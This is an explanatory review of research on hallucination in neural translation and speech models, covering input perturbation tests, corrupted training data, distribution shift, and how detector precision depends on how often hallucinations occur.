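# Measuring hallucination in neural models under injected noise and distribution shift, and what carries over to real use

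## Why researchers make hallucinations more frequent in order to study them

In research on text-generating neural networks, a hallucination is output with content that its source or the facts do not support. Hallucinations are easiest to see in translation. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) includes an example that professional translators identified. A German sentence invites guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply, but a neural translation system turned it into "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A language model that answers questions can also hallucinate when it has no source text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday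 is in autumn.

The hotel sentence is wrong because its German source does not mention the staff, though they may well have been friendly. The birthdays have to be checked against the facts, because the question does not contain the answer, and they are false. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that an output can meet one of these standards and fail the other: a summary may add a true detail that its document lacks, and a translation may accurately render a false statement. Translation systems are judged against the source, so that translation counts as correct.

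The term "hallucination" originally described an output's relation to its source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". As language models improved, the term widened to cover any untrue output, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). Smaller differences remain within translation. Guerreiro and colleagues do not count a mistranslated name or a translation that drops part of the sentence, whereas Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues included outputs that stopped short. A hallucination rate (the share of outputs that contain a hallucination) therefore means little without the definition and the data behind it.

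### How fluent text can lose its source

A neural translation system writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Call the source sentence x and the tokens already written y₁ to yₜ₋₁. In the notation of *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022), the network then computes

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the output and repeats the step with the longer output. During training, the network learns to give high probability to the next token of a human translation, given the source and the human's preceding words.

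The model predicts each word from the source sentence x and its own earlier output, but nothing forces it to use x at every step. After "The staff were very friendly and", the word "helpful" is likely in English whatever the German was. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) describes such a system as a language model of the target language, conditioned on a representation of the source. Older statistical systems had an explicit mechanism to make the output cover the whole source sentence, which neural systems lack. If the source is unlike anything in training, its representation may have almost no influence on the output. The output remains fluent because the model can continue it from the earlier words alone.

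Some direct evidence supports this account. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), researchers replaced the model's own opening words with the start of a random sentence in the target language. Even a very short random opening tended to make the model continue the text without regard to the source, and the source's remaining influence was spread thinly across its words. The source had more influence when the model had generated the opening itself. Because a random opening is an artificial condition, the result shows that this failure is possible but not how often it occurs unprovoked.

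The same formula applies to a language model answering a question, where x is the prompt. Often the prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must have learned it in training, and closer attention to the prompt would not help. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model, before any fine-tuning, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

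### Kinds of hallucination

A detached hallucination is fluent output with little or no relation to the source. Guerreiro and colleagues call it fully detached when there is no relation, as in the hotel staff example, and strongly detached when there is a little. In one of their strongly detached cases, a complaint about bus and subway ticket prices in Stockholm became a statement that a hotel stands in the centre of Stockholm, near the station. An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate output that repeats words or phrases the source does not repeat. The output for a definition of the term "aporia" was "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

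These labels describe the output, but hallucinations are also classified by the circumstances in which they occur. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) made standard the distinction between hallucinations under perturbation and natural hallucinations. A hallucination under perturbation occurs when a model handles an input acceptably, but the quality of its output collapses after a small change to that input, such as a misspelling or an extra word at the front. A natural hallucination occurs on an input that nobody altered. Raunak and colleagues use "natural" even for models whose training data they corrupted themselves. For questions about ordinary use, a stricter definition is more useful, which also requires that nobody deliberately corrupted the training data.

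Software can find a hallucination under perturbation by comparing the outputs before and after the change. Confirming a natural one has usually required a person who reads both languages, which slows every experiment down.

### The cost of waiting for rare errors

Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German–English system on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, ran it on the remaining third, and removed noisy pairs, which left about 1.3 million translations. Professional translators then read 3,415 of these, most of them chosen because an automatic signal looked suspicious. They found 294 hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. These make up about 0.02% of the 1.3 million translations, but the true rate could be higher because the translators didn't read the rest.

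Hallucinations are still rare, and so hard to observe, in systems built on large language models. For *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) had one such system, ALMA-7B-R, translate ordinary English news into five languages. They flagged a translation when its score on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning fell below a cut-off. The share of translations flagged ranged from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese, and ten million sentences yielded only 673 flagged translations into German. Native speakers checked samples of the flagged translations and confirmed 87% of the German ones and 97% of the Chinese ones as severe errors.

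When hallucinations are rare, researchers need very large samples to study them. At a rate of 0.02%, finding a hundred takes about 500,000 translations. At 35%, which Müller and colleagues measured for a system translating text outside the subject it was trained on, it takes fewer than 300. Standard translation test sets hold a few thousand sentences, and at 0.02% a set of 3,000 will more likely than not produce no hallucinations. A low rate makes it even harder to tell whether a remedy works. If a remedy halves the rate from 0.02% to 0.01%, a test on 100,000 sentences per system would produce about 20 hallucinations without it and 10 with it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. A fall from 35% to 17.5% would be clear from 200 sentences per system.

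Ordinary quality scores such as BLEU and chrF measure average quality, so a few hallucinations in a million sentences barely change them. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. chrF compares sequences of characters, so it gives some credit for a right word with a wrong ending. In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) trained English–German systems on the same data with different filtering, then ran strict error detectors over a million translations from each. The system trained on unfiltered data had a higher BLEU score than the one trained with standard filtering (32.4 against 31.4), but it had 37 detected hallucinations and the other had none. A third system, trained on data filtered with the detectors themselves, had 8.

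Some natural hallucinations are more common. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested models that cover 100 languages on translation into and out of English. Average hallucination rates ranged from 2.4% to 15.2%, depending on the model, for languages with little training data, but did not exceed 0.025% for well-resourced languages. The low figure is partly a result of the method, since the researchers set their main detector's threshold to flag about 0.02% of output on well-resourced benchmarks, but the difference between the groups is too large for that choice to explain. Summarisation and open question answering also produce hallucinations often enough to study directly. Hallucinations are rarest where systems work well, which is also where people are most likely to rely on those systems.

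### Three ways to raise the rate

Researchers have responded with stress tests, which are evaluations under conditions chosen to make hallucination frequent. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) lists the main ones. Some use injected noise, which means errors added on purpose to the input or the training data. For example, researchers can put a stray common word in front of an input sentence, or pair training sentences with translations of other sentences. Other tests use distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. A shift in subject or genre is usually called domain shift.

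Besides producing more hallucinations, a stress test lets researchers control what changes, which they can't do with hallucinations that occur naturally. If adding a word makes a good translation collapse, they know what triggered the collapse. They can also train two models that differ only in their bad data and attribute a difference in output to that data.

The methods also differ in how far they depart from ordinary use. Altering the inputs does not change the model, and users make some of the same alterations every day, such as typing errors, but not others. Corrupting the training data produces a model that nobody would deploy, although collections of web text do contain mismatched pairs. Domain shift may arise without researchers creating it because, as Müller and colleagues observe, developers often do not know what subjects their system will have to handle. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins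 nevertheless stopped amplifying hallucinations altogether because, they argue, it interferes with how models behave in their standard setting.

### What frequency does to a detector

A detector is a rule or model that flags outputs as likely hallucinations, and a change in the rate alters how far one can trust its flags. Take N outputs, of which a share π are hallucinations; π is the prevalence. If the detector has recall r, it flags r·π·N of the hallucinations. If it has a false-positive rate f, it also flags f·(1 − π)·N of the sound outputs. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

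precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π)).

Consider a detector that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, and give it a million outputs at different prevalences.

| Prevalence | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 315,000 | 6,500 | 98% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.02% | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |

Every row uses the same detector. At 35% prevalence its flags are nearly always right, but at 0.02% a reader goes through about 55 false alarms for each real hallucination found. For half the flags to be right at that prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.018% with recall unchanged. Statisticians call ignoring the effect of prevalence on precision the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reviews the literature on it.

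The effect appears in real tools that check academic references for invented citations, which Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested in *HALLMARK*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a checker, caught 48% of the hallucinated references in their main test set and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones. Because 54% of the entries in that set were hallucinated, about 92% of its flags were correct. If only 2% were hallucinated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of its flags would be correct, the best result among the checkers developed independently of the benchmark.

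The detectors' ranking by precision, however, hardly changed with prevalence. This is because the ratio of right flags to wrong ones equals (r/f) × π/(1 − π), so a change in prevalence multiplies that ratio by the same factor for every detector. A detector with a higher r/f therefore has higher precision at any prevalence. Prevalence can matter, though, when detectors are chosen by other criteria. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on the detection of AI-generated images, describes an ensemble of detectors that looked preferable until the researchers calculated its precision at 1% prevalence. The ensemble's precision was 13%, against 57% for a single detector with far fewer false alarms.

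The formula assumes that r and f are fixed, but they may not be. In the citation tests, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references that came mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of valid references from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data. So the formula corrects for the drop in a detector's precision that can occur because hallucinations are rarer in ordinary use, but not for any further drop that occurs because the outputs are different.

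### What may carry over

A finding from a stress test transfers if it also holds in ordinary use. It can transfer in some respects but not in others, and research on translation provides an example of each.

- Rate: Müller and colleagues' 35% came from a system trained only on medical text and tested on other subjects, but when the multilingual models met medical text, their rates did not consistently rise.
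- Ranking: among the four multilingual models built specifically for translation, and for languages with little training data, a mid-sized one collapsed least often under small input changes, while the smallest, SMaLL100, hallucinated least on unaltered text (the two tests covered partly different language pairs).
- Kind of output: corrupted training data gave Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt both detached and oscillatory outputs, and undisturbed systems produce both as well.
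- Cause: earlier work suggested that fully detached outputs are copies of training sentences, yet in the undisturbed German–English system only 4 of 44 distinct ones were exact copies, though the others did contain long stretches common in the training data.
- Detector or remedy: a rule that flags translations with a chrF score under 1%, which researchers had used under domain shift, flagged 2 sentences among the 1.3 million.

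*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes internal symptoms of hallucination that researchers first found with artificial inputs. A small classifier built on those symptoms also worked on hallucinations that people had marked in translations of natural text. This is evidence that artificial and natural hallucinations share a mechanism and that the detector is usable, but it doesn't show how often natural hallucinations occur.

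How well a detector appears to transfer depends partly on its test data. Belikova and Rykov sort such data by origin. Natural test data are genuine model errors from the ordinary task, like the 294 in German–English translation. Semi-natural data are also genuine errors, but they are collected under conditions that provoke them, so they over-represent whatever failures those conditions bring out. Synthetic data contain hallucinations that someone wrote or inserted on purpose, for example by replacing words in a sound translation. Synthetic errors are easy to produce and need no separate labelling, because whoever inserted the error knows where it is. However, they can be simpler than genuine errors. In the citation benchmark, the references that Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted seldom had more than one defect, whereas the faulty references from published papers usually had several.

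## Small changes to the input that make a translation collapse

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the test for hallucinations under perturbation in 2018, in the paper that later work usually cites as Lee et al. (2018). *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, gives the procedure:

1. Translate each sentence of a test set and score the output against a human reference translation.
2. Discard the sentences that score 0.09 or less, as poorly translated already.
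3. Insert one token into each remaining source sentence, at the beginning, at the end, second from the end or at a random place in the middle. The tokens are the 100 most common ones, the 100 rarest, 100 of middling frequency, and punctuation marks.
4. Translate the altered sentence.
5. Compare the new translation with the first one, and count a hallucination if the score is 0.01 or less.

The score is an adjusted form of BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, whereas the adjusted score uses only single words, with a weight of 1, and pairs of neighbouring words, with a weight of 0.8. Apart from BLEU's penalty for short output, that gives

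adjusted BLEU = p₁ × p₂^0.8,

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the comparison sentence, and p₂ is the same share for its word pairs.

Raunak and colleagues used a narrower version in 2021. They kept the thresholds (above 0.09 before the change, below 0.01 after it) but inserted only whole words and punctuation marks, using 30 drawn at random from the 100 most common. They put these only at the start of the sentence, which had been the most reliable place in the 2018 experiments.

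One of their German sentences means roughly "this is an unpleasant situation, which we want to avoid in future". The human reference is "that is an undesirable situation, we do not want that situation in the future", and their system's output was "this is an unpleasant situation that we're trying to avoid in the future". Counting the full stop and treating "'re" as a word, 9 of the output's 15 words and 4 of its 14 word pairs occur in the reference. The score is about 0.2, so the sentence passes the first threshold. Suppose that adding "und" to the front of the German sentence changed the output to "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". (A different system, trained on deliberately corrupted data, did produce that output for this sentence.) The two outputs share "the", "that", "this" and the full stop but no word pair, so p₂ and the score are zero, and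 the new output counts as a hallucination. The rule is so strict that if the football sentence had contained "in the", its score would have been around 0.04 and it would not have counted.

### How often the first systems failed

Agarwal and colleagues mainly tested a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence one token at a time, on translation from German to English. According to the summary, they could make it hallucinate on 73% of sentences when it always chose the most probable next token. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end, the figure was 48%. They also tested a very small version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and could make it hallucinate 15% of the time on average.

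The 73% and 48% are the shares of sentences for which at least one altered version caused a failure. With 300 tokens and some punctuation marks to place at any of four positions, the search can choose from more than 1,200 altered versions of each sentence. The figures therefore measure how easily someone looking for a failure can find one, and a user who makes a single mistake in the input faces a much lower risk.

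Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, trained systems on United Nations documents in Chinese and English. They selected test sentences whose translations had a BLEU score above 0.5, deleted each character in turn, and read every output whose score fell below 0.1. When "Maternal breastfeeding" lost its first letter, the Chinese output was about raising funds for UN peacekeeping. For the smaller of their two English-to-Chinese systems, 14,722 deletions in 351 sentences produced 18 severe errors. That is 0.12% of the deletions, but it could be as much as 5% of the sentences.

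Shi and colleagues found severe errors in 0.007% to 0.32% of altered inputs across all their systems, counting deletions of whole words as well as characters. Only some of these errors were hallucinations, because they also included outputs that left English words untranslated or dropped part of the sentence. Identifying the severe errors required reading the outputs. In the experiment with 18 severe errors, the fall in BLEU had picked out 96 candidates, and in the other 78 the system had only mistranslated a word.

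The 2018 paper also tested remedies, and the most effective was to add an altered copy of every training sentence to the training data, which doubled its size. However, this protected the system better against the kinds of token and the positions used in training than against others. Testing the remedy with the same alterations used in training would therefore overestimate how well it protects against real users' mistakes.

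### Why memorised sentences are fragile

Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the part of the network that writes the output was unstable, but the remedies they built on that idea were inconclusive. Raunak and colleagues proposed that the fragile sentences are those the model has memorised. They measured memorisation by asking how much a model's translation of a training sentence depends on having seen that sentence:

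mem(A, S, i) = E[M(h, i)], h trained on S − E[M(h, i)], h trained on S without i.

Here S is the training set, i is one sentence pair in it, A is the training procedure, h is a model that A produces, M is a score for h's translation of i, and E is the average over models. If models trained on a pair average 0.95 on it and models trained without it average 0.15, its memorisation value is 0.80. A value near zero means that a model can translate the sentence about as well after training only on other pairs.

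Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on random subsets of IWSLT-2014, a German–English collection, with about 101,000 of its 160,000 pairs in each subset. Training a separate set of models without each pair would have taken far too much computation. On average, each pair was missing from three or four of the ten models, so the same models could be reused across pairs. The researchers excluded pairs that were missing from fewer than two. They ran the perturbation test on the 100 most memorised sentences and on 100 random others, and repeated it with three choices of M.

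| Score used for M | Memorised sentences that collapsed (of 100) | Random sentences that collapsed (of 100) | Collapses in total, memorised / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 / 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 / 2 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 | 4 | 30 / 5 |

With chrF, up to 3,000 attempts on the memorised sentences (30 tokens for each of 100 sentences) gave 431 collapses, about one in seven. The same number of attempts on random sentences gave one. Chance cannot explain that difference, but it could easily explain the 8 against 4 in the last row. That weak result may come from poor identification of the memorised sentences, because exact match is a crude measure of memorisation. A translation that differs from the reference by one word scores the same zero as a hallucination. Raunak and colleagues also used BLEU and kept only sentences that at least four models had not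 seen, which makes the estimates more accurate. The number of random sentences that collapsed then fell to zero, which supports this explanation.

They also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each source word influences the next output word. For memorised sentences, attention was concentrated on fewer source words, and more of it went to the last token (0.35 on average, against 0.25 for random sentences). Earlier researchers had found similarly deficient attention in hallucinated translations, and the memorised sentences showed it even before anyone altered them.

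Raunak and colleagues connect the result to a theory that Vitaly Feldman published in 2020. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a large share of the examples belong to rare types with only one or a few members in the training set. A model can't learn a general rule from a single example, but it can memorise the example, which helps if another of the same type turns up later. Feldman showed that such memorisation may be necessary for accuracy close to the best possible. If so, hallucination under perturbation is partly a side effect of useful memorisation, and suppressing memorisation to prevent it might reduce accuracy on rare inputs.

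Raunak and colleagues altered training sentences because a memorisation value exists only for sentences in the training data. Most of what users enter is new to the model, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. A new sentence that closely resembles a memorised one may be fragile in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

### The test on multilingual models

The early experiments used small systems for one pair of languages. In 2023 Guerreiro and colleagues applied the test to much larger systems, translating Wikipedia sentences from English into 31 languages. They tested three sizes of M2M-100, a family of models covering 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model. They also tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

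They altered the sentences in ways that resemble ordinary slips:

- Misspelling: each character had a 1% chance of being changed.
- Insertion: one of the 50 most frequent tokens or a punctuation mark went in front of the sentence.
- Capitalisation: each word had a 10% chance of receiving a capital letter, and at least one word in every sentence was affected.

The thresholds use spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for every language and is scored from 0 to 100. A sentence qualified only if every model's translation of it scored above 9. Guerreiro and colleagues then ranked the qualifying sentences by their average score across the models and kept the top fifth. They counted an output as a hallucination under perturbation if it scored below 3 after the source sentence was altered. The next table gives the average hallucination rates by how much training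 data the languages have.

| Model | Little data (7 languages) | Medium (19 languages) | Much data (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100, 0.33 billion parameters | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M-100, 0.4 billion | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0 |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0 |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0 |

These rates are hundreds of times lower than those of 2018. The models are better, but the test is also easier, because it makes a few random changes to each sentence instead of searching for one that makes the translation collapse. The failure counts are also small. SMaLL100's 0.017% is consistent with one failure in about 6,000 altered sentences, and with samples of that size, the zeros in the same column are compatible with true rates of up to about 0.05%.

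Most of the failures occur in a few languages. SMaLL100 collapsed in only two of the seven languages with little data, so its rate in those two must have averaged about 0.75%. Both SMaLL100 and the largest M2M-100 model collapsed much more often than the smallest M2M-100 model when translating into Asturian, a language of northern Spain, although the three M2M-100 models share the same training data. A ranking of models based on these averages could change with the choice of languages. It could also change with the choice of models, because a sentence is tested only if every model in the comparison translates it acceptably.

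The final version of the study, which Guerreiro and colleagues published later in 2023, adds a check by human annotators. They read 223 of the flagged translations, more than half of the total, and found content detached from the source in 194 (87%). Another 19 had different errors, and 10 were correct. So a flagged translation is usually a hallucination in this report's sense, even though the rule measures only a fall in quality. The annotators saw only flagged translations, so the check could not show how many hallucinations the rule missed.

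### Failures of a different kind

ChatGPT often failed in ways that the conventional models did not. Some outputs were in the wrong language, some continued past the end of the translation, and others were remarks about the task. When "it" was added before a sentence about Luxembourg's history, the Vietnamese output was a statement that the sentence was in English and could not be translated. Two misspellings in a sentence about sharks produced a request, in Lithuanian, to translate that sentence. ChatGPT also produced detached translations. When "or" was added before a sentence about Italian and Latin, the output was a Croatian sentence about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance. None of ChatGPT's failures were oscillatory, whereas the conventional models often repeated characters.

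Almost all of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked ChatGPT to translate the same altered sentence again. They had used its default settings, under which the model picks tokens partly at random. The test assumes that the extra word caused the collapse because nothing else changed, but some collapses may have come from random sampling instead. Separating the two causes would also require translating the unaltered sentence many times and counting how often that fails.

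GPT-4 had fewer failures than ChatGPT in languages with little data, and none on a second set of texts, most of them published after its training data ended.

### Hallucinations that the test cannot count

The test measures how unstable a system is near its good translations. By design, it excludes sentences that the system already translates badly, including every natural hallucination, because an output unrelated to its source would not pass the first threshold. Guerreiro and colleagues had to leave out Tamil because too few Tamil translations were good enough. This selection helps explain why, for languages with little data, the M2M-100 models collapsed on at most 0.3% of altered sentences but hallucinated on an average of more than 10% of unaltered ones, in a partly different set of language pairs.

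The same study found almost no correlation between how well a model had translated a sentence and whether the translation later collapsed (between −0.05 and −0.02, depending on the model). Among well-translated sentences, then, quality is a poor guide to fragility. The result gives little evidence about whether good translations are less fragile than poor ones, because the test had already removed the poor translations and an outcome this rare can hardly produce a high correlation.

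A simple formula shows where the test's result would fit into the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a share q of users' sentences contain a slip, and the system would translate a share a of those acceptably if the slip were absent. Then

hallucination rate = (1 − q)·n + q·[a·c + (1 − a)·b],

where n is the rate on sentences without slips, c is the rate at which good translations collapse because of a slip, and b is the rate on sentences with slips that the system would have translated badly anyway. The perturbation test estimates only c. If q is 10%, a is 90% and c is 0.1%, collapses contribute 0.009 percentage points to the total. Even that calculation requires slips like those of real users, because the rate from a search for the worst possible token would make c far too high.

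### Newer models and real typing errors

Several later studies measure how noise affects translation quality, but don't count hallucinations. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of words and tracked the fall in COMET, a quality score from a neural network trained on human judgements. They estimated that if every word contained a swap, English-to-French scores would fall by 71 points for a conventional single-pair model, 22 for the multilingual model NLLB, 19 for Tower (a language model adapted to translation) and 4 for GPT-3.5. On clean text, the four models scored within about one point of each other.

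Size and the number of languages do not fully explain the improvement. The 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 model lost nearly as much quality as the conventional one, but an NLLB model of similar size was robust. The M2M-100 results from 2023 may therefore overstate how fragile newer multilingual systems are. A model that is robust on average can still hallucinate. As the noise increased, NLLB and GPT-3.5 produced worse translations that were still fluent, so a reader who saw only the translation would have had little warning of the errors.

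Peters and Martins also checked whether their results held for naturally occurring errors. They took social media posts for which annotators had written corrected versions, translated both versions, and compared the estimated quality of the translations. The conventional model lost the most quality and GPT-3.5 the least in all four directions tested, which matched the broad ranking for inserted errors. Of the two models in between, Tower lost less than NLLB in every direction, although NLLB had usually coped better when the researchers replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys.

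Correcting spelling before translation helped with artificial errors but lowered scores on real text. When at least half the words contained inserted errors, a spelling corrector raised the conventional model's score by more than 40 points. On a collection of Reddit posts, both correctors that Peters and Martins tried lowered every model's average score by about a point or more. Only about 2% of the English words in that collection are misspelled, so the correctors had few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones.

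How realistic the errors are also affects the result. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated typing errors based on each language's keyboard layout and the way people type. On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these errors natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random errors. At a 10% error rate, a small Gemma 3 model's translations scored almost the same with realistic errors (35.4) as with random ones (35.5). At 70%, the scores were 29.7 and 24.2. Heavy random noise therefore overstated the damage from typing errors, possibly because the training data already contained many real ones. But corrections taken from Wikipedia's edit history, some of which replace whole words, did even more damage than random noise (22.5).

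Missing words may harm a translation more than misspelled ones. *Lius*, a 2026 paper on translation into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia, describes a model that could recover the meaning of a word that had lost its first letter. When whole words were deleted, its output sometimes contained unrelated words, such as "bini" (wife). The paper gives examples but no rate. Shi and colleagues found that deleting a word caused severe errors more often than deleting a character in all four of their systems.

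Researchers at Alibaba argue that standard tests have become too easy for current models. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* describes their October 2025 paper, in which they report that many models have near-zero hallucination rates on existing benchmarks, "masking their true vulnerabilities". They found that even leading models still hallucinated frequently in translation, and built a harder benchmark to expose this.

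## Corrupting the training data to produce hallucinations

Altering an input can expose a weakness in a trained model, but it doesn't show what caused it. To look for causes in the training data, Raunak and colleagues also trained translation models on deliberately corrupted data. They wanted to know whether particular patterns of bad data produce particular kinds of hallucination. If so, a developer who saw repetitive output from a working system would know what to look for in its training data.

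### Four ways to pair sentences wrongly

Raunak and colleagues started from the 160,000 German–English pairs they had used to study memorisation. To these they added 21,000 pairs in which the target sentence was not a translation of the source, so that about 12% of the enlarged training set was wrong. They drew the bad pairs from WMT 2014, a larger collection, and from 21 mismatched pairs that they had put together. Each of four models received a different pattern:

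- Unique–unique: 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target.
- Repeat–repeat: 21 sources, each with one fixed wrong target, and every pair repeated 1,000 times.
- Repeat–unique: the same 21 sources, 1,000 times each, with a different wrong target every time.
- Unique–repeat: 21 wrong targets, 1,000 times each, with a different source every time.

A translation network has an encoder, which turns the source into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which writes the output from it. Raunak and colleagues expected the patterns to affect these parts differently. If one source comes with a thousand different targets, the decoder has to produce many sentences from the same representation, which could make it unstable. If a thousand different sources share one target, the encoder has to give unrelated sentences the same representation, and the error can spread into its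 lower layers. Unique–unique pairs also expose the network to errors in many contexts, whereas it can memorise 21 fixed pairs. They left a rigorous test of this reasoning to later work.

They then had each model translate the 21 German sources from their mismatched pairs and identified the hallucinations by hand. The last column gives BLEU on the ordinary test set.

| Added pairs | Hallucinations (of 21) | Oscillatory | Exact copies of a training target | Test BLEU |
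|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| Unique–unique | 7 (33%) | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| Unique–repeat | 9 (43%) | 1 (5%) | 8 (38%) | 33.26 |
| Repeat–unique | – | 16 (76%) | 0 | 34.03 |
| Repeat–repeat | – | – | – | 33.89 |

Repeat–unique noise produced mostly oscillatory output. Given the sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, the model trained with this noise began its translation "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades". With unique–repeat noise, eight of the nine hallucinations were copies of a training sentence. The repeat–repeat model reproduced the wrong targets it had memorised. The patterns were similar but weaker from English to German, with 10 oscillatory outputs under repeat–unique noise and only 2 copies under unique–repeat.

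Test BLEU stayed within half a point of the clean model's score, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have noticed nothing.

The percentages are much less certain than the differences in the kind of hallucination. Seven hallucinations in 21 sentences are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 57%, so the experiment can't show which of the first two patterns causes hallucinations more often. The 76% was measured on sources that the repeat–unique model had seen a thousand times each with wrong targets, so it doesn't estimate how often such a model would oscillate on new sentences. The unique–repeat model had seen the 21 targets but not the sources, and only the unique–unique model had seen neither.

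The evaluation sentences also resembled the WMT text, which complicates the results. In the unique–unique and unique–repeat training sets, every WMT source had a wrong target, while the original 160,000 pairs were mostly sound. A model could therefore have learned that WMT-like sentences have unrelated translations and still have translated sentences like the original ones well, which would help explain why BLEU hardly moved. In a real collection, bad pairs may be mixed more evenly with good ones.

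### When one model's output trains another

Developers often train translation models on the output of other models. In knowledge distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's translations instead of human ones. In backtranslation, a model translates text from the target language into the source language to create extra training pairs. Raunak and colleagues tested whether these methods multiply the hallucinations that bad data causes.

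To count hallucinations automatically, they took the 1% of outputs least similar in meaning to their sources. Among these, they flagged an output if the model had also produced it for a different source, or if it repeated a four-word phrase at least two more times than any four-word phrase occurred in the source.

For distillation, the models retranslated the original 160,000 German sentences. The rule flagged 41 of the human translations, and these numbers of machine translations:

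| Noise in the translating model's training data | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Unique–unique | 119 |
| Repeat–unique | 124 |
| Repeat–repeat | 136 |
| Unique–repeat | 688 |

Raunak and colleagues compare every noisy model's count with the count of 41 and conclude that all of the noisy models amplify hallucination. But the count rose to 120 without added noise, so only unique–repeat noise clearly made a difference. Some of the 120 may also not be hallucinations. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied a similar repeated-output rule to undisturbed German–English translation, only 10 of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations.

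For backtranslation, the models translated a million English sentences from WMT 2017. The rule flagged 7,280 outputs with unique–repeat noise, 5,009 with unique–unique, 12 with repeat–repeat and 3 with repeat–unique. There was no noise-free model for comparison, but the last two counts make it unlikely that such a model would have had thousands of flagged outputs. The rule can flag at most 1% of outputs, or 10,000, so the largest count is close to the limit. Without the similarity condition, 176,184 outputs from the unique–repeat model would have counted as repeats.

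Unique–unique noise made no difference in distillation but a large one in backtranslation, probably because the two used different text. The model had seen correct translations of the sentences used for distillation, while the million sentences used for backtranslation came from the same kind of collection as the bad pairs. Raunak and colleagues did not train new models on this output, so they measured how many errors it contained but not how many a model trained on it would repeat.

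### Wrong transcripts and copied sentences

A speech recogniser can also learn from mismatched pairs. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the same four patterns to add recordings with the wrong transcripts to 360 hours of read audiobooks. The added recordings amounted to 8% of the original data in one round and 16% in another. Frieske and Shi counted a transcript as a hallucination if it was fluent but almost unrelated in meaning to the correct one.

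With 8% noise, hallucinations made up 1–2% of the output in most cases and 8% with unique–repeat noise. The patterns became clear only at 16% noise. As in translation, the unique–repeat model mostly copied the repeated training sentences. Oscillation was most common with repeat–repeat noise, whereas in translation it had come from repeat–unique noise. Repeated wrong targets were therefore linked to copying in both tasks, but a developer who sees oscillation can't infer which type of noise caused it.

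The effect on the overall score, word error rate, also differed. This is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Averaged over four test sets, it was 11.4% for the clean model, between 12.2% and 15.4% for three of the noisy ones, and 27.4% for the unique–repeat model, which is high enough that a developer would have noticed.

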